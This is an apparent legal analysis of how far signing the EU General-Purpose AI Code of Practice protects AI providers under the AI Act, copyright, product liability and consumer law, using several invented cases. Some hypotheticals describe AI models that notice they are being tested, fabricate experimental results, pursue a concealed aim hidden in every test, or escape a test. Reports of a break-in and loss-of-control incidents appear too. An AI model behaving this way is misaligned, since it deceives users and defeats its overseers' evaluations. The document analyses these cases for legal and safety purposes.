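A signatory can do everything the Code asks, including running state-of-the-art tests, and still release a model that harms people. Lawyers call a rule a safe harbour if it guarantees that a company escapes legal consequences by taking certain steps. The AI Act has no such rule for signatories, but they can build an argument for protection from the provisions it does have:

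1. Article 55(1)(b) requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to eliminate them.
2. The Code is an adequate way of doing so.
3. The signatory followed the Code.
4. The signatory therefore did not infringe Article 55(1)(b), even though its model caused harm.

The Commission would have to take this argument seriously. Its weakest point is the assumption that the company followed the Code, because several of the Code's most important terms are open to interpretation.

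### Mitigating a risk without eliminating it

Article 3(2) defines risk by the probability of harm and its severity, so a company mitigates a risk if it lowers either one. A company that cuts the chance of a blackout from one in a hundred to one in a thousand has mitigated that risk, even though the blackout may still happen.

The Court of Justice has decided a similar question under the GDPR, which requires "appropriate" security for personal data. In 2019 hackers stole the data of more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023), the Court held that the theft alone did not prove that the agency's security was inadequate. It also held that judges must examine whether the measures suited the risks, not just how the agency meant to meet its duty. If the same approach applies to Article 55, harm alone would not prove that a signatory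 infringed it, but a court could still find an infringement when the signatory had followed a good procedure.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, seems to expect more of providers. He says in La Gazette France's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* that EU law requires the models they put on the market to be considered safe. Article 55 doesn't contain this requirement, and even Article 9(5), which mentions the "elimination or reduction" of risks from high-risk AI systems, allows for some remaining risk.

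However, a provider can rarely defend itself fully by arguing that nothing more was possible. Article 55(1)(b) doesn't limit the duty to mitigate systemic risks to what is technically feasible, whereas Article 9(5) requires reductions only "in as far as technically feasible" and the duty to mark AI-generated content in Article 50(2) has a similar limit. A provider that knew of no technique for making its model safer could still have restricted the model or kept it off the market.

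### What the Commission found adequate

The Commission judged the Code adequate in August 2025 by comparing its text with the duties in the Act. It did not examine any company's tests or decide that any particular model was safe enough. A signatory can therefore cite the assessment to show that its general approach is sound, but not that it applied the approach well to the model that caused the harm.

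Much of the early scholarship gives the Code more legal weight than it has. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) both state that complying with the Code creates a presumption of conformity. The amending regulation of July 2026, which came after both works, expressly rules this out.

Verfassungsblog (2025) argues more carefully, likening the Code to harmonised standards and predicting that the Court of Justice will recognise it as "part of EU law". The Court recognised a harmonised standard in this way in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), partly because of the standard's legal effects. The prediction is therefore less likely to come true now that the lawmakers have described the legal effect of codes as limited. Even if it does, the main result would be that the Court could interpret the Code. A signatory would still have to show that its actions were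 enough.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who represented the member states in the negotiations, also treated the Code as subordinate to the Act. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, written while the Code was still a draft, Benifei and Artigas (2025) asked the Commission to reject any version that did not reflect the Act's core principles. Their letter has no legal force, but it makes it harder to claim that the lawmakers meant the Code to replace the duties in Article 55.

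The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote the day after the Code was published that it is "not a 'safe harbour'" and must be implemented diligently. This is correct, but it doesn't settle what happens to a company that does so and still causes harm. Scholars have only begun to work on such questions. The first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models was launched in April 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026).

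### Whether the signatory really followed the Code

A signature is poor evidence of adherence. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, also compares how well developers document their models. The mean score was 27.6 for the 18 models from signatories and 26.3 for the 21 from other developers, too close to tell which companies had signed. Signatories scored lower on training data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on computing power and energy (5.6% against 16.7%). This doesn't show that they broke the Code, since most of the documentation it requires goes to the AI Office and to business customers, not to the public.

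A signatory's records are better evidence. They will usually establish whether it hired outside evaluators or sent its Model Report on time, but not whether its mitigations were "appropriate" or the remaining risk "acceptable". The company has to judge both before release, and the Commission may later review the same records and disagree.

Because these terms are open, a signatory can't know in advance both that it has followed the Code and that doing so is enough to meet Article 55(1)(b). If a mitigation is appropriate only when it keeps the risk acceptable, a company that followed the Code has almost certainly met Article 55(1)(b) too, but it can't be sure that it followed the Code until the Commission has judged its mitigations. If "appropriate" instead means that the company took certain recognised steps, it can be sure that it followed the Code, but those steps may not have been enough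 for its model.

How much this matters depends on whether the company's judgment or the Commission's prevails. A signatory can argue that the Code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Commission should ask only whether the company's decision was reasonable. The Commission can reply that the duty to mitigate comes from the Act, and that a company can't lower it by choosing lenient criteria. The Commission has the stronger argument, but it should still be slow to reject a decision that competent experts could have made on the evidence available at the time. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* (2025) finds that ambiguities in the legal provisions leave the AI Office substantial discretion.

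The EU courts would limit that discretion somewhat. They generally give the Commission some latitude on complex technical questions, but in *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. To reject a signatory's safety case, the Commission would have to explain what the company got wrong, not merely state that the risk was unacceptable.

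### Protection from what?

A provider cares not only about whether it infringed the Act, but also about whether it will be fined, ordered to add safeguards, or made to withdraw its model from the market. Adhering to the Code helps with each of these three consequences to a different degree.

Following the state of the art helps most against a fine, which requires both an infringement and fault. A company that cannot rebut the charge that it did too little may still show that it was not negligent. It is then unclear whether the Commission could formally declare the infringement without imposing a fine, because the Act doesn't provide for such a decision. In competition law, the Court of Justice allowed such declarations in *GVL* (7/82, 1983), provided the Commission had a legitimate interest in making one.

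Adherence helps much less against an order to add safeguards, because the Commission can issue one without finding an infringement, after an evaluation that raises serious concern about a systemic risk. This is a common arrangement in product safety law. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, national authorities must require corrective action when a high-risk AI system presents a risk even though it "complies with this Regulation". It would be odd if lawmakers had meant compliance to shield the most powerful models from similar orders. The same reasoning applies to an order to withdraw a model if milder measures can't contain the danger.

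The Act offers a safe harbour from fines to companies in regulatory sandboxes, where they develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Under Article 57(12), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the authority may not fine a participant for infringing the Act if the participant keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The lawmakers could have given signatories of a code the same protection, but they didn't. Even in a sandbox the protection is limited, since the authority can still suspend the tests and the participant remains liable for damage to others.

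### Intent and negligence

Article 101(1) allows the Commission to fine a model provider only if it acted "intentionally or negligently". For most other fines under the Act, Article 99(7)(i) lists intent or negligence as just one of the circumstances to consider.

The Act doesn't define either term, and the EU courts haven't yet interpreted them in this context. The courts would probably borrow from competition and data protection law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), which concerned a property company's storage of its tenants' data, the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it actually knew it was breaking the law. The company's management doesn't need to have known about the conduct. If an engineer at a signatory wrote an email warning that a safeguard didn't work, the company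 could hardly defend itself by saying that the board never saw the email.

Relying on someone else's opinion of the law is usually no excuse for breaking it. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), Austrian freight companies had fixed prices after a law firm advised them that their agreement was legal. The Court held that neither a lawyer's advice nor a national authority's decision could save a company from a fine. A signatory has a better excuse, because the Commission itself judged the Code adequate and told companies that they could show compliance by adhering to it, and no other authority can enforce Article 55.

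That excuse covers only what the Commission endorsed. It works well if the Commission accuses a company of using the wrong general method, for example because the Code's approach to estimating risk turns out to be flawed. It does little for a company that ignored specific information it had about its own model, because nothing in the adequacy assessment could have led the company to believe that it could overlook its own test results.

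Careful adherence also produces evidence that can later be used to prove negligence, because a signatory runs more tests than it otherwise might, writes down their limitations and keeps the records. A careless company has fewer incriminating documents, but this is a limited advantage because negligence also covers dangers the company should have known about, including obvious ones it didn't look for.

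The EU courts accept open terms in laws that carry fines and expect professional companies to take advice on what they mean, so a signatory may struggle to argue that terms such as "mitigate" are too vague to support a fine. The Commission has sometimes chosen not to impose a fine when a legal question was new. In 2014 it found that Motorola had abused its dominant position by seeking an injunction over a patent, but did not fine it because the EU courts had not yet ruled on such conduct and national courts disagreed about it. The first signatory to lose a dispute over what counts as acceptable risk could ask the Commission to waive a fine for the same reason, but would have no right to this, and the argument would be weaker for the next company.

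### Four invented cases

The likely results differ a good deal between a company that could not have foreseen the harm and one that had reason to expect it. In the table, each model is assumed to have systemic risk and to be on sale in the EU. The deception case is split in two because the result depends on what else the company did.

| Case | Infringement of Article 55? | Fine? | Order to add safeguards? | Withdrawal? |
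|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adherence, then unforeseen harm | Probably not | Very unlikely | Likely, after an evaluation | Only if nothing milder works |
| Tests can't exclude deception, but the company has other tested safeguards | Probably not | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Tests can't exclude deception, and the company has no other safeguards | Probably | Likely | Likely, if an evaluation supports it | Possible |
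| Every developer's usual method, but worse than published research | Quite possibly | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Non-signatory with identical measures | Same as for the signatory | Same, but without credit for commitments | Same | Same |

Suppose a signatory sells an agent that manages stock for hospital pharmacies. The signatory keeps every commitment in the Code, and its outside evaluators find nothing alarming. A year later, a supplier changes the date format in a shared database, which causes a kind of failure that no researcher has described. Agents in four countries misclassify most of the medicine as expired and have it destroyed, and patients go without treatment.

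The company probably hasn't infringed Article 55(1)(b). The Commission would ask whether a competent team writing risk scenarios should have thought of the problem. The outside evaluators didn't raise it and the published research didn't cover it, which suggests that the answer is no. The company must still report the incident, and it can no longer call the problem unforeseen once it has learned of it. If it leaves the agent unchanged for another month and the same thing happens, it will have great difficulty denying negligence.

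Over time, fewer harms will count as unforeseen. According to La Gazette France, Benifei argues that the Act anticipated the loss-of-control incidents of 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose agent escapes from a test in 2027 can't plausibly say the escape was unforeseeable.

**Tests that can't rule out deception.** Another signatory has an AI research assistant that works on its own for days. In half of the company's tests for deception, the model writes that it is probably being tested. The company records that it can't rule out deception in real use, and releases the model anyway. Months later, customers discover that the assistant has been inventing experimental results.

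The company had a reasonable basis for release if a separate system checked the assistant's work and the company had tested that system against an assistant instructed to defeat it. The Commission might still show that the checks were too weak, but it would be disputing a judgment the company had made with some care.

Without such safeguards, the company's own records are the best evidence against it, because they show that it identified a possible systemic risk and did nothing to mitigate it. It therefore probably infringed Article 55(1)(b) and was at least negligent. The article covers only systemic risks, so the invented results would have to threaten large-scale harm, for instance by entering the evidence on which regulators approve medicines. The company also broke the Code, which allows it to proceed only after determining that the risk is acceptable.

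A company would be unwise to leave its doubts out of the records, because the Code requires it to describe the limits of its assessment, and an incomplete answer to a formal request from the Commission carries the same maximum fine as an infringement of Article 55.

In a hypothetical case, every large developer checks its models for deception by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. In January 2027, a university publishes a better method, which examines the activity inside the model and catches twice as many of the models that researchers have trained to deceive. It works on large models, the software is free, and two other research groups confirm the result. In October, a signatory releases a new model after checking it for deception with only the old method.

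The signatory has broken the Code, because the state of the art goes beyond what developers normally do. It is less clear whether it has also infringed Article 55(1)(a), because that article refers to standardised tests and a nine-month-old method may not be one. The Commission could answer that a standardised test no longer reflects the state of the art if everyone in the field knows of a better one.

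The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), a case on defective products. It held that the state of scientific and technical knowledge means the most advanced knowledge, not an industry's usual practice, provided that knowledge was accessible to the producer. If the courts read Article 55 the same way, the company would have a weak defence. Its defence would be much stronger if the university had published only three weeks before the release, or if nobody had yet tried the method on a large model.

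Doing the same as every competitor would help the company a little when the Commission assessed how serious the infringement was. It wouldn't rule out negligence, since the company had promised in writing to use better tests than its competitors used if such tests existed. The EU courts also don't accept the argument that other companies have got away with the same infringement.

A competitor that never signed the Code sells its own pharmacy agent. The competitor has the same tests, evaluators and records as the signatory that made the first agent, and its agent makes the same mistake about the dates.

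Article 55(1)(b) imposes the same duty on both companies, so if the signatory did enough, its competitor did too. The competitor could also claim to "adhere" to the Code by following it without signing, but the Act gives that claim little support. Article 56(7) treats adherence as something the AI Office invites companies to do, and it mentions companies that want to "join" the code. The competitor hardly needs the claim, though, because it can compare its measures with the Code's, and the Commission would struggle to explain why the same measures were adequate at one company but negligent at the other.

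If the Commission fines both companies for some other lapse, the competitor gets no credit for commitments under the Code, because it made none. It can only argue that its careful conduct made the infringement less serious. The signatory's advantage looked larger when the Code was published. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* relays a warning by Scannell and his colleague Leo Moore that the Commission would support, rather than penalise, signatories that fell short. That leniency ended in August 2026. A company's safety work is now its main protection, and signing adds rather little.

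### How much protection signatories should have

Providers can fairly complain about this result, since they can spend millions following a document that the Commission calls adequate and still not know whether they have complied. When the Code appeared, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, said that the Act was "badly in need of clear guidance" but objected that the Code imposed a disproportionate burden, as IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) reports. The two complaints are in tension, since clearer guidance on safety would probably mean a longer and more prescriptive Code. But uncertainty gives companies less reason to be careful if careful and careless ones face similar risks of punishment.

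The Commission has good reasons not to guarantee that particular tests are sufficient. If it had done so in 2025, companies could still be relying on those tests after models had learned to recognise them. Keeping the standard open lets the Commission respond to new evidence without rewriting the Code. For now it prefers technical discussions to formal proceedings, but a company can't safely treat that preference as legal protection. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) warns that the Commission's future conduct is hard to predict, partly because other EU bodies, including the European Data Protection Board and the Agency for Fundamental Rights, have called for strong enforcement.

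Civil-society groups fear that companies will get too much protection. In July 2026 SaferAI and other organisations sent the Commission a letter, described by Soares, urging it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect loss of control just because there had been no visible warning. Experts already saw the Hugging Face break-in, which Soares also reports, as an example of that risk.

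Supporters of the open letter to the European Council of November 2026 want the Commission to follow its requests for information with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their evaluation results and computing power use, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk, the letter's supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament.

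The argument for protection assumes that the signatory followed the Code, but the evidence for this usually comes from documents that the signatory wrote. External evaluators are a partial check, but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers have substantial influence over the terms of an evaluation, and that there may not be enough qualified evaluators. Public bodies can also struggle to get access. La Gazette France reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, which the American government had restricted from distribution abroad. If the Commission protected companies on the basis of their own reports, it would reward them for writing good reports as much as for doing good safety work.

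Better checks would also help honest signatories, because independently confirmed records would be more credible. Such checks might also make a limited safe harbour possible. The EU could extend the sandbox rule to model providers, so that the Commission would not fine a company that followed in good faith a detailed safety plan agreed with the AI Office. The Commission could still order new safeguards or the model's withdrawal, so the public would lose little protection from a dangerous model.

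But someone at the AI Office would have to understand each plan well enough to approve it. The Office's safety team is small, and Lawfare cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Until the Office is much larger, its approval of a plan would often mean only that it had found no obvious mistake, which is a weak basis for exempting a company from fines.

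## What signing changes in courts and under other laws

Authors, patients, competitors and consumer organisations can also sue a signatory, and the Code helps the signatory much less against them than against the Commission. The Code is evidence of compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, but most private claims rest on other laws with different requirements.

In *Grimaldi* (C-322/88, 1989), the Court of Justice held that national courts must take EU recommendations into consideration even though they are not binding. The same probably applies to opinions, so a national judge interpreting Article 55 would have to consider the Commission's opinion that the Code is adequate, but could still disagree with it.

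### Copyright

Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with copyright law, but a company with a good policy can still copy a book unlawfully. Under the recitals of the copyright chapter, as published by the European Commission, adherence to the Code "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". Signatories remain responsible for checking that their measures comply with each member state's copyright law before copying anything there. Rightsholders who suspect a signatory of infringement must still go to court, as Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice Published* points out.

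A company can follow the Code's copyright chapter and still infringe copyright. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages that web crawlers should not visit, and other widely adopted machine-readable signals. But the chapter leaves rightsholders free to reserve their rights in any appropriate manner. If a newspaper uses a less common format, a signatory's crawler might miss it. The signatory would not have broken the Code, but a court might still find an infringement.

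Companies can also buy the data. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the drafters removed a measure requiring companies to check where protected content in third-party datasets came from. A signatory could therefore buy a collection of pirated books without checking its source and still keep its commitments on crawling, but copyright law would apply to every book.

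In November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled against OpenAI, which had signed the Code, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. The judgment was open to appeal, and because the models were older than the Code, it doesn't show whether following the Code would help a company in court.

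Following the Code might reduce the damages a signatory has to pay. Under Article 13 of Directive 2004/48/EC, courts must award damages against an infringer that knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing. A signatory that looked carefully for rights reservations could argue that it had no such grounds. A court could still order the signatory to stop, and member states may make even innocent infringers pay. The argument weakens once a rightsholder complains through the contact point the Code requires.

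Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, says the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from narrow exceptions, so a signatory that trained on personal data unlawfully can't use the Code as a defence.

### Liability for defective models

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers compensate people for damage caused by defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. (Article 2 originally read "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither the new directive nor the old one. The EU corrected this in May 2026.)

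Models released earlier remain under the 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover software. An old model could come under the new rules if its developer substantially modifies it, because the modified version counts as a new product.

The new directive expressly covers software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Recital 13 mentions AI systems but not general-purpose AI models. A model supplied commercially is very probably covered anyway, either as a product or as a component of another company's product. If it is a component, the model's provider and the other company can each be liable for the whole damage. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

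The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, which includes death or injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have relied on these rules after the July break-in, even if they had applied by then.

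### A patient's claim

Suppose the signatory released its hospital pharmacy agent in January 2027. After a supplier changes its date format, the agent has usable medicine destroyed. A patient misses her epilepsy tablets, has a seizure and breaks her hip.

She must prove that the agent was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company's care in developing the agent is irrelevant, so it cannot defeat her claim by proving that it kept every commitment in the Code. Another party's mistake, such as the hospital staff's failure to check the agent's orders, does not reduce the company's liability to her.

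Article 10 gives her several ways to have the court presume a defect, although the company may rebut the presumption:

- **An obvious malfunction.** An agent that destroys good medicine because somebody wrote the dates differently seems to qualify, and adherence to the Code would make no difference.
- **A breach of mandatory safety requirements** meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. Breaking the Code isn't enough, because the Code is voluntary. She would have to show a breach of a law such as Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act, and here the company's adherence is good evidence in its favour.
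- **Excessive difficulty in proving the defect**, for example because she would have to explain how the model works inside. She then only has to show that a defect is likely.
- **A refusal to disclose evidence.** Once her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant documents, which would probably include its Safety and Security Framework and its Model Report. The court can protect trade secrets, but if the company withholds the documents, the court presumes a defect.

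No court has decided whether Article 55 counts as a product safety requirement for this purpose. The company could argue that the directive refers to products that break the rules, whereas Article 55 imposes duties on companies and concerns only large-scale harm. The patient could reply that the duty to mitigate systemic risks exists to make models safer, and that those risks include dangers to public health. The company's argument is a little closer to the wording. The presumption fits more easily with the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, because those rules set requirements for the systems themselves, such as automatic logging.

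The company also can't use the exemption for defects that result from complying with "legal requirements", because the Code isn't a legal requirement and the agent's misreading of dates didn't result from complying with it.

### The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect

The company's best chance of avoiding liability is Article 11(1)(e), which exempts it if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under recital 52, as in *Commission v United Kingdom*, the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company itself knew. A signatory's records help show how thoroughly it and its outside evaluators looked for defects, but they don't prove that nobody else could have found this one.

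In the patient's case, the defence would probably fail. Under the directive, it depends on whether the defect could be discovered, not whether a careful company would have thought to look for it. No researcher had described this kind of failure, but anyone who had connected the agent to a database with a different date format would have seen it. The company would probably have to compensate the patient, even though it has probably met its duty under Article 55(1)(b).

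Hidden misalignment is a harder case. If the agent destroyed the medicine in pursuit of its own aim, which it had concealed in every available test, the company would argue that the defence was written for exactly this situation. The wording of Article 11(1)(e) gives that argument some support.

The patient's best answer to this defence is a German case about a car whose airbags inflated without a crash (VI ZR 107/08, 2009). The Federal Court of Justice held that the defence applies only if the general risk of a design was undiscoverable, so an undiscoverable fault in the specific product is not enough. AI developers know that their models may be misaligned, and the Code requires signatories to consider this risk. The defence would therefore fail under the German approach, and the company's own Framework would help to show that the risk was discoverable.

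Recital 32 also supports the patient. It states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. The recital concerns whether a product is defective, not the defence, but it would lose much of its effect if the defence covered all unexpected behaviour by a model. The patient therefore has the slightly better argument, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on this question under the new directive.

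Knowledge gained after release may count against the company too. Article 11(1)(e) refers to the time of release "or" the period in which the product remained within the manufacturer's control, and a company that can still update its model remains in control. If researchers publish a test in 2028 that would have exposed the misalignment, and the agent injures somebody in 2029, the company could argue from the word "or" that only the state of knowledge in 2027, when the model was released, matters. Recital 52 supports the opposite reading because it mentions only the period of control.

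In some countries the defence may not exist. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive, and Article 18 of the new directive lets member states keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce exclusions for specific categories of products if the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest.

### Claims based on negligence

The hospital can't use the directive to recover the cost of the destroyed medicine, but it may have a claim under its contract or national negligence law. A judge deciding a negligence claim asks what a careful developer would have done, and the Code is an obvious reference. Adherence would probably help a signatory more here than in a product liability claim, and breaking a commitment would probably hurt it more. The result could differ from country to country, since the Commission withdrew its proposed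 AI liability directive in 2025.

### Advertising the signature

A signature can also create a new liability if the company uses it to attract consumers. Article 6(2)(b) of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) treats some broken promises under a code of conduct as misleading. Its conditions fit the Code only partly:

| Condition | Does it fit the Code? |
|---|---|
| The rules are a code of conduct, which no national law imposes | Yes, despite the name "code of practice" |
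| The company has undertaken to be bound by them | Probably |
| The broken commitment is firm and verifiable | For some commitments |
| The company indicates in its marketing to consumers that it is bound | Only if it chooses to |
| The breach is likely to change the average consumer's decision | Possible, but hard to prove |

Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the Code creates no legally binding obligations, so a signatory would dispute that it had undertaken to be bound. A consumer organisation could answer that the directive covers rules that companies accept voluntarily, and that signatories "commit" to the Code's measures. That is probably enough to show an undertaking to be bound, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

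Some of the commitments are firm enough for a court to verify, such as reporting a cybersecurity breach within five days, while others, such as promoting a healthy risk culture, are closer to aspirations. Signatories do not promise consumers an aligned model. A court could verify that a company had determined its model's risks to be acceptable before releasing it, but would find it much harder to verify that the company was right.

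The European Commission's *Guidance on the Implementation/Application of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* treats breaches of codes containing environmental commitments as possible misleading actions, and there is no obvious reason to treat safety commitments differently.

The directive covers only practices directly connected with selling to consumers. It applies if a company tells people subscribing to its chatbot that it follows the EU's safety code, but not if the company makes the same claim in an annual report for investors. A signatory that never mentions the Code to consumers faces little risk under Article 6(2)(b).

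Annex I to the directive bans certain claims whether or not they affect consumers' decisions. A company may not claim to be a signatory when it isn't, so one that withdraws from the Code should remove the claim from its website the same day. xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, might mislead people by saying that it had signed "the Code". A company also may not claim that a public body has approved its product when it hasn't. The Commission assessed the Code, not the signatories' models, so calling any of those models "approved by the European Commission" would be false.

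National law determines who can sue, and competitors may be among them. Meta, which never signed, could in principle challenge a signatory's advertising. Under Article 11, a court can order a company to stop an unfair practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence. It can also require the company to substantiate its factual claims, and treat them as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. A signatory that advertises its adherence might have to prove it with documents it expected only the AI Office to read. An amendment that took effect in 2022 also lets consumers harmed by an unfair practice claim compensation themselves.

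### Representative actions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020) lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people at once. Article 110 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 110*, adds the Act to the list of laws they can enforce through such actions. To get an order that a company stop an infringement, an organisation does not have to show loss, intention or negligence, so in that respect its task is easier than the Commission's in a fining case.

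These actions cover a provision only to the extent that it protects consumers. The duty to have a copyright policy is a poor basis for such an action because it mainly protects rightsholders. The duty to mitigate systemic risks is a better basis, since it protects the public's health and safety. A signatory could cite its adherence to the Code in its defence, because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance and doesn't limit this to dealings with the Commission. Adherence would therefore help a signatory more here than in a copyright or product liability case. An organisation seeking compensation would need another legal basis, such as the product liability directive, because the AI Act gives consumers no right to damages.

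It is unclear whether an organisation can bring a representative action under Article 55. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over model providers, so a provider could argue that a national judge who ordered it to add safeguards would be exercising those powers. The organisation could reply that Article 110 covers the whole Act, and that Article 88 excludes national regulators but not courts. Both readings are reasonable, and no court appears to have chosen between them. Until the Court of Justice does, an organisation would be safer basing its case on consumer law or product liability where the facts allow.
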